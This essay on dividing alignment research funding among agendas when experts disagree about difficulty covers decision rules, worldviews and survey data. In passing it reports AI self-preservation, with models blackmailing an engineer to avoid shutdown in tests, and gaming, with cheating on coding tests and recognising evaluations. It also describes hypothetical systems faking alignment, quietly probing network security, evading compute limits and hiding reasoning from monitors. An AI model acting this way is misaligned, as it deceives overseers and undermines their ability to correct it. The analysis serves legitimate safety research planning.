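# Choosing a portfolio of alignment research when experts disagree about how hard alignment is

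## The funding decision and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. The many lines of research on this problem include trying to read a model's internal workings and looking for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors do. An agenda is one such line of research, with its own methods and account of how it would reduce risk.

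Alignment research agendas compete for the same money and people, and their value depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If modest improvements to current training methods are enough, research that assumes those methods will fail is mostly wasted. If current methods will break down on more capable systems, money spent on refining them achieves little. Experts disagree about this, and funders have to divide the budget before the experts agree.

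### Who decides, and with how much

Philanthropic foundations supply most of the grant money. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations), and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Only part of that goes to alignment research. Even so, one recent grant of $160 million, to a new alignment organisation called Resolution under Geoffrey Irving, nearly equals Coefficient Giving's 2024 total for the whole area.

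Other funders are giving more too. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of best guesses from public information, puts the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy at $350 million for 2026 and the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, at $250 million. The digest's entries for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, up from a little over $500 million for 2025. Some of this money is counted twice because funders also give through one another.

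Governments give less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that includes money from companies and charities. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round attracted more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects. AISI planned another round for the summer of 2026, but its page *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

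AI labs face this decision when they divide researchers and computing time among agendas, and some also face it when they fund outside work. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, as the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* confirms. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* gives the company's reason: "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable". OpenAI therefore wants some research to go ahead that would matter even if today's dominant methods fail to scale.

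Funding is rising fast enough to question whether the budget is still a real constraint, and more money is probably coming. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Before that listing, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cited an estimate that the Anthropic and OpenAI share offerings together would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets across all causes.

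But other resources besides money can run short. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its work, and says that the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and that if the position stays empty the money usually goes unspent for another year. One commenter doubted this and named five organisations that could make good use of an extra $10 million. The grantmaker replied that an organisation's uses for more money can be worthwhile and still fall below the return the funder demands. So "budget" in what follows means whichever is scarcest of dollars, grantmakers' attention and researchers.

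Holding money back until the experts agree is also a choice, and a bad one if some of those experts are right. Coefficient Giving notes that many experts now think AI capable of transforming society may arrive sooner than they used to expect, potentially within the next few years, and that organisations need time to hire and expand.

### Portfolios, beliefs and expected value

A portfolio is one complete division of a budget among agendas. Funders have good reason to compare whole portfolios instead of grading agendas one at a time, because agendas compete for money and can also help each other. For example, a tool for inspecting a model's reasoning is more useful once somebody has worked out which kinds of reasoning are dangerous. *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, by Baker, Bosetti and Salo, makes the same point about public research on clean energy, where technologies jointly determine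 how reliable and affordable a power system is. Its budgeting problem has the same structure as the alignment one, and much of the vocabulary here comes from it. The number of possible portfolios grows quickly. Five energy technologies with three possible spending levels each already give 3⁵ = 243.

To compare portfolios, a funder needs to estimate what each would achieve. In alignment, that estimate cannot come from a track record, because nobody has built many superhuman AI systems and counted how many stayed under control. Probability here therefore means a degree of belief, or how confident a person is in an outcome given everything they know. One careful person may give an agenda a 20% chance of success while another with the same evidence gives it 60%.

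In decision analysis, a "belief" is a complete probability distribution over outcomes, given the portfolio chosen. It depends on the portfolio because funding changes the odds. For example, a belief has to include the probability of finding a reliable method of oversight if oversight research gets $10 million, and the probability if it gets $100 million.

A belief and a way of valuing outcomes together yield an expected value, the average of the possible results with each result weighted by its probability:

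V(x, f) = Σ f(z | x) · U(z)

Here x is the portfolio, z is a possible outcome, f(z | x) is the probability of that outcome under belief f, given that portfolio, U(z) is how good the outcome would be, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Suppose two experts agree that a working method of oversight is worth 100 units and failure is worth nothing. If one gives the portfolio a 30% chance of producing the method and the other gives it 5%, their expected values for the portfolio are 30 and 5, and the difference comes entirely from f.

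The experts supply f in the formula, and the funder supplies U. This matches the division of responsibility that Baker and colleagues describe for policy advice, where experts say what outcomes a decision would lead to and the policy maker decides how much those outcomes matter.

Experts' opinions about alignment tend to be connected. A researcher who expects current training methods to fail on more capable systems will usually also have views on how visible the failure would be, how much warning there would be, and which kinds of research could still help. A worldview is a connected set of such beliefs that implies how hard alignment is and how much each agenda would contribute. In calculations, each worldview is represented by one belief f, which covers every portfolio.

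Philanthropists often use "worldview" more broadly. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* applies the term to sets of assumptions that are moral as well as factual and strategic, such as whether animal suffering counts and how to weigh lives saved today against lives in the future. Its four worldviews cover global health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animal welfare. Two alignment researchers who disagree about every technical question would probably still share the catastrophic-risk worldview. This makes their dispute easier to handle in one respect, because they can score results on a common scale. Coefficient Giving doubts that this is possible across its four worldviews. However, moral beliefs sometimes enter arguments about alignment funding, and then the researchers may no longer share a scale.

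The remaining term is diminishing returns. The first money to reach an agenda tends to go to its best ideas and most able people, and later money to weaker ones. Suppose the first $10 million spent on one agenda lowers the risk of a catastrophe by 3 percentage points and the next $10 million lowers it by 1 more, while the first $10 million spent on a second agenda lowers it by 2. A funder with $20 million does better to split the money evenly between the two (3 + 2 = 5 points) than to put it all into the first agenda (3 + 1 = 4 points). A single expert with settled beliefs would split the money too, so supporting many agendas is not, on its own, evidence that a funder has a policy for handling disagreement among experts.

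### Risk and deep uncertainty

If all the experts shared one belief, the funder would face ordinary risk. The research results would still be unknown, but everyone would accept the same odds, so the funder could look for the portfolio with the highest expected value. The funder faces deep uncertainty when there are several plausible beliefs and no agreed way to weight them. The portfolio that is best under one belief may then be poor under another.

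Deep uncertainty comes in degrees. Cox (2012), in *Confronting Deep Uncertainties in Risk Analysis*, asked how analysts can still help when nobody knows the correct probabilistic relation between acts and their consequences. Baker and colleagues take two of Cox's levels as the boundary of their own method. At level 3 there is a set of plausible beliefs, for instance because experts disagree. At level 4 there is a complete lack of information about futures, models, outcomes and the weights to place on them. (Terminology varies, and some writers keep the phrase "deep uncertainty" for situations nearer to level 4.)

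The methods for choosing a portfolio under disagreement all need level 3. Somebody has to list the worldviews, and each worldview has to yield at least a rough expected value for every portfolio under consideration. At level 4 there would be nothing to compare. The methods do not require anyone to say which worldview is right, and several do not require weights.

Alignment seems to meet this condition only in part. The main positions are on record, and many of the people who hold them are willing to put numbers on them, which is level 3. But OpenAI warns that progress may depend on breakthroughs that change the shape of the alignment problem and which approaches are useful. A worldview that nobody has formulated yet cannot be on the list. The recommendations from any method therefore depend on which worldviews somebody thought to include, and refining the arithmetic does not change that.

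A funder can use a list of beliefs in two ways. The more traditional way, Baker and colleagues note, is to combine the beliefs into a single distribution, usually by a weighted average, and then maximise expected value as if the experts agreed. The alternative is to keep the beliefs separate and look for a portfolio that performs acceptably under each.

### What "acceptable under each worldview" can mean

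Many people would agree with that aim, partly because it is vague. Analysts often call such a portfolio "robust", a word that covers many different methods. *Economic analysis of adaptive strategies for flood risk management under climate change* attributes this variety to the concept being normative, because what counts as robust depends on how one thinks a good decision should treat the possibilities it does not favour. The choice of meaning has practical effects. Baker and colleagues point to earlier work on energy research in which changing the decision rule significantly altered the best mix of investments.

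A small invented case separates four meanings. Two worldviews assign expected values to four portfolios, on a common scale where higher is better.

| Portfolio | Value under worldview 1 | Value under worldview 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 3 |

On the **never beaten everywhere** reading, a portfolio is unacceptable only if some other portfolio does at least as well under every worldview and better under at least one. Portfolio D fails because B is better under both worldviews. A, B and C pass because switching from any one of them to another makes things worse under at least one worldview. The test makes few assumptions that anyone could object to, but it often leaves several portfolios to choose from. Belief dominance turns this test into a formal method.

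Under minimax regret, the funder chooses the portfolio whose largest shortfall from the best available value is smallest. The best available value is 10 under worldview 1 and 5 under worldview 2. Portfolio A falls 4 short under worldview 2, C falls 5 short under worldview 1, and D falls 4 short under worldview 1. The funder chooses B because it is never more than 3 short.

A funder may care less about how far a portfolio falls short of the best one than about whether it reaches some minimum, or floor, whichever worldview is right. A floor of 3 rules out portfolio A and leaves B, C and D. D passes even though B beats it under both worldviews, so a floor alone does not guarantee a sensible choice. Raising the floor to 5, the highest any portfolio can meet, leaves only C, which scores 5 under both worldviews. Economists call the search for options that meet a set standard "satisficing", and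 *A Satisficing Framework for Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty* adapts it to cases where several probability distributions link a policy to its outcomes. A floor is hard to justify for alignment because the funder would have to say how much risk reduction is enough.

Whether a portfolio is **fair to each view** depends on how the funder divides the money, not on anything in the table. A funder might give each worldview half of the budget, to be spent by that worldview's standards, and accept whatever portfolio results. The result could be D, with each half spent on one worldview's favourites and nothing spent on the compromise in B, even though B is better than D by both standards. Coefficient Giving divides its resources among worldviews according to how credible it finds each one. It concedes that this will fail to maximise impact by any single standard, but accepts the loss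 because it doubts that any neutral standard would justify giving one worldview the whole budget.

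## How experts disagree about the difficulty of alignment

Published opinion on the difficulty of alignment falls roughly into four positions. Some researchers think present methods will largely be enough. Others think the problem can be solved, but only through sustained engineering. A smaller group thinks it is nearly impossible to solve for the kind of AI that companies now build. Others reject the question because they expect AI to remain a normal technology whose risks people can manage by other means. Much of the disagreement is about how well the behaviour of today's models predicts that of more capable ones.

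### A scale of difficulty

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has compared the possible difficulty of alignment to projects ranging from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to settling P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) turns this comparison into a ten-level scale. Each level corresponds to a method that would be enough to align "transformative" AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change how much danger AI poses overall.

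| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, provided nobody sets a plainly bad goal |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer |
| 3 | Constitutional AI: an AI supplies additional feedback to cover unusual cases |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: methods that let people supervise work they could not check unaided |
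| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants have helped to improve |
| 6 | Oversight that also uses interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but containable systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalise from their training |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the basis of today's leading systems |
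| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible in principle |

The levels are ordered by difficulty but not evenly spaced. Martin suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8, and treats the ordering as open to correction.

A 2024 sequel, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, describes what people would observe at different points on the scale. If level 2 is right, models fail openly, and developers can usually fix the failures as they appear, much like software bugs. The sequel's example is an automated research system that tried to get around limits on its computing time and download unauthorised software because its objective rewarded only finished research. It made no effort to hide this, and its developers noticed.

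At level 6, a model has acquired its own long-term goal and behaves well in order to reach it. The sequel describes a hypothetical factory-scheduling system that produces excellent schedules while quietly studying the factory's network security. It passes up small gains and waits until it is certain it can seize more computers. Better behavioural tests would not expose such a system because it would behave well in all of them, so the evidence would have to come from inside the model.

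At level 8 a system's abilities jump suddenly, which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls a "sharp left turn". Methods that removed deception from weaker systems stop working on the stronger one, and developers may get only one attempt to align it. Until the jump, a world at level 8 could look much like a world at level 3, so good results on present models cannot rule out level 8.

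Experts also disagree about how powerful an aligned system needs to be. Martin cites the view of Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, that people only need a method that can align an AI capable of taking over alignment research, not one that works at every level of intelligence. Two people can therefore agree about how difficulty rises with capability and still disagree about what level of capability human researchers' methods need to reach.

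### From "nearly solved" to "nearly impossible"

Researchers who think present methods are nearly enough argue that language models acquire an understanding of human values from vast amounts of human writing, which earlier systems, trained by trial and error in simulated games, never did. They add that progress has been gradual enough for developers to correct their mistakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, an early 2026 article, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because more speculative alignment work seemed to have "no point". Garriga-Alonso argues that new models cost too much and improve too smoothly for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage, so the field can survive many failures.

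David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has also become more optimistic. In January 2026, Dalrymple's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI fell from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. A 5% chance would still justify a great deal of research.

Leike shares some of this optimism but thinks the hardest part remains. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) describes a worrying start to 2025. Companies were using more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and several of the resulting models cheated on coding tests or lied. Anthropic tracked the problem with automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. Scores improved greatly between the Claude models of May and November 2025, and Leike credits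 fairly simple changes in training.

Leike calls this alignment on "easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Nobody has worked out how to align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Leike's plan is to build an AI that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, then have it work on the harder problem. Humans could check its work because it would be working in their own field. The plan's acknowledged weakness is tasks without a clear right answer, which include much of alignment research. Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on supervising such tasks and made little progress.

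Evan Hubinger, who has led alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, agrees that current models are fairly well aligned but is much more worried about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger argues that the field had not yet encountered the problems expected to make alignment hard. Human reviewers could still tell a good transcript from a bad one, and the misaligned models that had turned up were easy to catch, often because they wrote out their intentions in their reasoning.

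In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the odds of catastrophic misalignment arising by each of three routes. The first was initial training on text, which Hubinger put at 5–10% and has since lowered to 1–5%. The second, at 10–15%, was that reinforcement learning would bring out a malign character from the many that a model has learned to imitate. The third and most likely, at 20–25%, was reinforcement learning on long real-world projects, such as running a company. These projects reward a system for gathering money and influence whatever its final aim. Hubinger expects that enough of this training would produce a system that pursues its own goals over long periods. Such a system would have a reason to fake good behaviour during training, because doing so protects its goals from correction. Companies had done little training of this kind by late 2025, so their models' good behaviour up to then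 is weak evidence about this route.

Hubinger supports the plan to automate alignment research, but wants people to work on the hard parts now, because somebody has to align the automated researcher first and there may be little time left once it exists. For a funder, whether to start that work now is the practical difference between two experts who agree on most of the facts.

The most pessimistic researchers expect current approaches to fail however much effort goes into them. According to Transformer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, still fears that there will be too little time for trial and error before AI reaches human level. Soares's sharp left turn is one way current approaches could fail. On this view, researchers will keep getting encouraging results until systems become much more capable, and those results will then turn out not to apply to the more capable systems.

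The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told a similar story with dates in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. AI systems automate AI research, reach superintelligence within about a year and, in one of two endings, kill nearly everyone in 2030. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says in AXRP's 2026 podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that misalignment was the team's median view when it began writing, but that he is "generally confused" about the odds of alignment going well and finds them among the hardest things to forecast. The team also tried to write a good ending in which alignment requires a slowdown of more than two or three months, but had trouble making the geopolitics realistic. The team's pessimism therefore comes as much from the speed of events as from the difficulty of the research.

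Estimates of extinction risk are poor measures of difficulty for the same reason. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, told an interviewer in December that safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, believes the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and large investment in safety could lower it to 7%. A funder needs to know how much a given portfolio would reduce the risk, which a single probability of catastrophe does not show.

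### The normal-technology view

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this line of questioning starts in the wrong place. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) divides the feared loss of control into two steps: AI systems gain power as their capabilities grow, and then they act against human interests. Alignment researchers tend to be pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they concentrate on the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on keeping AI systems from acquiring that much power.

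They expect ordinary institutions to do much of this work. An organisation will not let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, and a system that interprets instructions absurdly would fail early. Auditing, monitoring and restricted access can then limit the damage when something goes wrong. They treat deceptive behaviour as an engineering problem for developers to deal with as they go. This view does not fit naturally on Martin's scale, because the scale assumes that very powerful systems need to be aligned.

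In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that more research could settle the question. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold.

In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team rejects this distinction. It points out that skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of death from nuclear war have differed by a factor of ten, so that risk has no agreed objective probability either. It adds that people unsure whether a danger exists should not act as if they were sure it doesn't, citing commentators who dismissed Covid-19 as too speculative in early 2020. The team accepts that auditing and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human level, but expects them to fail against far more capable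 systems.

This exchange stems from a disagreement about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop. The AI Futures Project expected the loop to begin within 2 to 10 years of mid-2025 and to overturn most assumptions about what AI cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that improving its own design does not let a system overcome the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives. Leike wrote in January 2026 that recursive self-improvement had begun.

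### What a survey of AI experts found

The public positions come from a small number of prolific writers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a wider group by emailing 1,090 people with graduate-level training or professional experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the 111 who responded, about 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the group averages differed widely on some of them.

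| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

(Field defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

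The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to believe that the risks are overstated, that AI will have no goals of its own and that an off switch will be enough. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect AI to have a drive towards self-preservation and to prioritize safety research. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

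The respondents least concerned about AI were also the least familiar with concepts from safety research. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight and 33% for the alignment problem itself. Field infers that explaining basic concepts better would help. But concern could instead lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The most concerned respondents, however, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

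The survey is a weak basis for weighting worldviews. Only one in ten people replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The clusters are also looser than their names suggest. Field linked two beliefs wherever their correlation reached 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) criticises the better-known division between AI "ethics" and AI "safety" on similar grounds, because the two supposed camps overlap and disagree internally. Most important for a funder, the survey's statements are about whether AI poses a serious danger, not how hard that danger is to remove. Leike, Hubinger and Yudkowsky would probably all land near the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, although they differ about what research to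 do.

### How the same evidence supports opposite conclusions

Plenty of new evidence appeared in 2026, and one might expect it to narrow these differences. In May, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) described Anthropic's attempts to stop its models misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers first trained a Claude model on about 10,000 examples that resembled the test and showed an assistant behaving well, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the example answers also included ethical reasoning. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advises a person facing a dilemma, worked at least as well and led to better results on a broader audit.

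An optimist can take this as support for Leike's claim that simple measures achieve a lot. A modest amount of training on the reasons for good behaviour changed what the model did in situations quite unlike the training examples, and alignment needs this kind of generalisation.

But Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases similar to the test can improve the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, yet it misbehaved far more often than its successors in unfamiliar situations. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* stresses that such training makes the test less informative. The finding also weakens one part of Leike's case from January, which cited near-zero scores from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike and Hubinger both co-authored the Kutasov paper, so their outlooks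 don't differ because they saw different data.

A model may also score well because it recognises a test. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Sonnet 4.5 appeared 0% misaligned on Anthropic's evaluations but had in fact become much better at noticing them. Leike thinks such awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. Anthropic removed a dataset that had made a later model, Opus 4.5, more suspicious of tests, and the final model was less aware of them and less misaligned.

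Results like these do not resolve the disagreement, as a simple example shows. Suppose two people each start with even odds that alignment is easy or hard, and both think a good test result is 90% likely if it is easy. The first thinks a good result is only 30% likely if alignment is hard, so after seeing one, their probability that alignment is easy rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. The second thinks hard-to-align models would also pass 80% of the time, because they would hide their faults or because the faults appear only in stronger systems. Their probability rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they disagree about which test results to expect at this stage if alignment is hard, and more good results of the same kind will not quickly settle that.

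People also interpret evidence of failure differently. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reports that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Its more than two dozen sources describe models that are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hide their reasoning or give human monitors a misleading version of it. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

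A pessimist would see current methods failing as models become more capable, as predicted. Someone who expects sustained engineering to work could reply that the companies found the problems before release and have begun to respond. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic delayed training a recent model to improve security. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that a company holding back an unreliable product is the kind of friction they expect. This last reading fits least well, because the companies can keep using the models themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the AI Futures Project had argued that the dangerous acceleration would happen inside AI labs, where there is little to slow adoption.

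The report relies on anonymous staff accounts rather than measurements, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, it fits Hubinger's expectation that misaligned models would get better at concealment, and it counts against the view that present methods are nearly enough. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between the views of people who expect years of hard engineering and those who expect failure, since both groups predicted trouble at about this point.

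### Why the middle ground is hard to find

Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their guide that it is surprisingly hard to find a position between *AI 2027* and their own view, though many people look for one. Each view is a causal account with its own assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, all of which support one another. Someone who combines pieces of both therefore risks inconsistency. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong.

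Averaging experts' timelines can produce a forecast that none of them holds. The AI Futures Project expected self-improving AI in 2 to 10 years. It guesses, from a historical analogy in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, that they place the end of the "normal" period 50 to 100 years away, though they have given no such number. Averaging the two ranges gives 26 to 55 years, but neither account offers a reason to expect the change then. The AI Futures Project expects AI research to speed itself up as soon as AI can do the work, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to absorb AI slowly for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan.

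Compromise on policy has the same problem. Keeping powerful AI in few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it would worsen the risks of a normal technology by concentrating power. Making powerful AI widely available could reduce those risks but make a superintelligence harder to contain. A half-measure could bring the harms of both policies without fully securing the benefits of either.

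This argument applies to blending the accounts themselves, and it does not show that a funder must choose one. A funder can give one account a 30% probability and the other 70%, without believing in a world halfway between them, and then ask how a portfolio would do in each. Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to the numbers, because they think probabilities of AI catastrophe are based on neither a record of similar cases nor a reliable model. That is a separate objection, and it applies to pooling the experts' probabilities even where their accounts are compatible.

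Discussion has not brought the two sides together so far. In the year before their guide appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor took part in eight to ten moderated conversations with people who disagree with them, and they found that talking live made it much easier for the two sides to understand each other. They were also working with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement of the points both agree on. But Narayanan and Kapoor report that on how fast AI is spreading through the economy, where data already exist, each side seems to grow more certain of its own reading as the evidence comes in.

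## What each research agenda is worth under each worldview

To apply any rule for choosing a portfolio, a funder needs estimates of how much good each portfolio would do under each worldview. A natural measure for alignment research is how much it lowers the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, in percentage points. If extra funding for an agenda lowers that probability from 20% to 18%, the agenda removes 2 points. A point means the same thing under every worldview, so the estimates are on the same scale. In the formula for expected value, this means setting U to 100 for a future without the catastrophe and 0 for a future with it, then subtracting the expected value without the funding from the expected value with it.

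### What goes into an estimate

An expert can build such a figure from smaller judgements. Suppose they put the risk at 30% if the funder does nothing, and think extra money for oversight research would raise the chance of finding a working method from 20% to 40%. They also expect that companies would adopt a working method half the time, and that adopting it would cut the risk by two-thirds. The funding would then reduce the risk by 0.2 × 0.5 × ⅔ × 30 = 2 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but listing each judgement separately shows where two experts disagree, such as on whether researchers can find the method or whether companies would use it.

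*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the term "safety tax" for what developers give up by using a safety method, usually some performance. Its extreme example is a rule against building anything more capable than the AI of 2010. Following the rule would be safe, but developers would ignore it. A method with a high tax can work perfectly in the laboratory and still remove little risk, because developers may not use it.

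An agenda's value also depends on the starting risk. Research could reduce risk the most if alignment is moderately hard, because there is little risk to remove if alignment is easy, and most of the risk may remain whatever the funder does if it is extremely hard. Published estimates rarely separate the starting risk from how much of it research can remove. To value one agenda using Greenblatt's 7% figure in Transformer, for example, a funder would also need to know the risk without the extra effort and the agenda's share of the reduction.

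The estimate should also cover only what extra money would add to what others will spend anyway. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue by Arb Research, estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, which adjusts models by optimising their outputs. This figure is rough because the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. Most of these people work in AI companies, which have commercial reasons to fund the work, so a philanthropist's next million dollars may change little, however useful the work is.

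### The main families of agenda

Better training and testing is the family closest to what companies already do. Researchers reward good answers, write examples of good behaviour and audit the resulting model. This is enough if the difficulty of alignment is at levels 1 to 3 on Martin's scale. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) lists the assumptions behind a related method that steers a model's internal signals while it runs. They include smooth progress, models that learn roughly human concepts, and models that find it hard to deceive people without practice. Someone who accepts such assumptions has good reason to put most of the money into this family, but anyone who doubts that models would find deception hard would expect the tests to become unreliable as models improve.

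Researchers have proposed several forms of scalable oversight. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the theory that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task into pieces that weaker AIs can do, and a stronger one is trained on the combined results. Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that these methods must eventually work on the hardest tasks, where no human will know the right answer.

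Hubinger argues for interpretability because a more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test, but will not clearly get better at avoiding the thought that it is acting. If so, researchers could still learn from their mistakes by looking inside the model after behavioural tests stop being informative. Interpretability and scalable oversight are worth most to people who expect trouble at levels 4 to 7, where a model's good behaviour is no longer sufficient evidence of alignment.

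Theoretical research aims to predict how a system will generalise from its training, or to prove that a training process will produce a system with certain properties. It matters most at level 8, where lessons from weaker systems no longer apply to stronger ones. It also yields little for the resources it takes. According to *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, the resources needed for each step forward rise steeply with difficulty, partly because researchers cannot yet produce the failures they want to prevent and have to rely on toy models. One commenter replied that AI assistance could make the rise less steep.

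(Methods for limiting the damage an untrusted model can do would mainly buy time for the other research, which is how Hubinger sees them.)

A worldview can allow for more than one level of difficulty. According to *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, some researchers think alignment will probably be either fairly easy or very hard. They could reasonably fund training and theory and give less to everything in between. The article also links the most pessimistic view to advocates of pausing AI development. These advocates may think a slowdown is worth more than any alignment agenda, in which case the money would be best spent outside the alignment budget.

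### A survey of research priorities

Experts have scored many of these agendas, though the scores are not quite what a funder needs. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) aimed to rank technical research on AI reliability and security by its promise. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey covered 105 research areas in 20 categories. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and produced 546 assessments, or about five per area.

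In each assessment, the rater scored two statements about a research area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra investment over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25, leaving out 29 areas with too few ratings.

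Evaluation and monitoring did well. Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first of 76 with a score of 21.25, although only three people rated its importance and four rated its tractability. Debate ranked 32nd with 14.35 and iterated amplification 47th with 12.89. Training on AI feedback, the method at level 3 of Martin's scale, ranked 69th with 8.68. The question was about what another $10 million would add, so this low score does not show that respondents thought such training useless.

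The amount of disagreement is more informative than the ranking. This table shows the three areas with the highest variance, then the three with the lowest. The last column averages the variances of the two ratings.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 2.80 |
| Feature and circuit analysis (a branch of interpretability) | 3.43 | 3.17 | 2.56 |
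| Datacentre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 2.21 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 0.44 |
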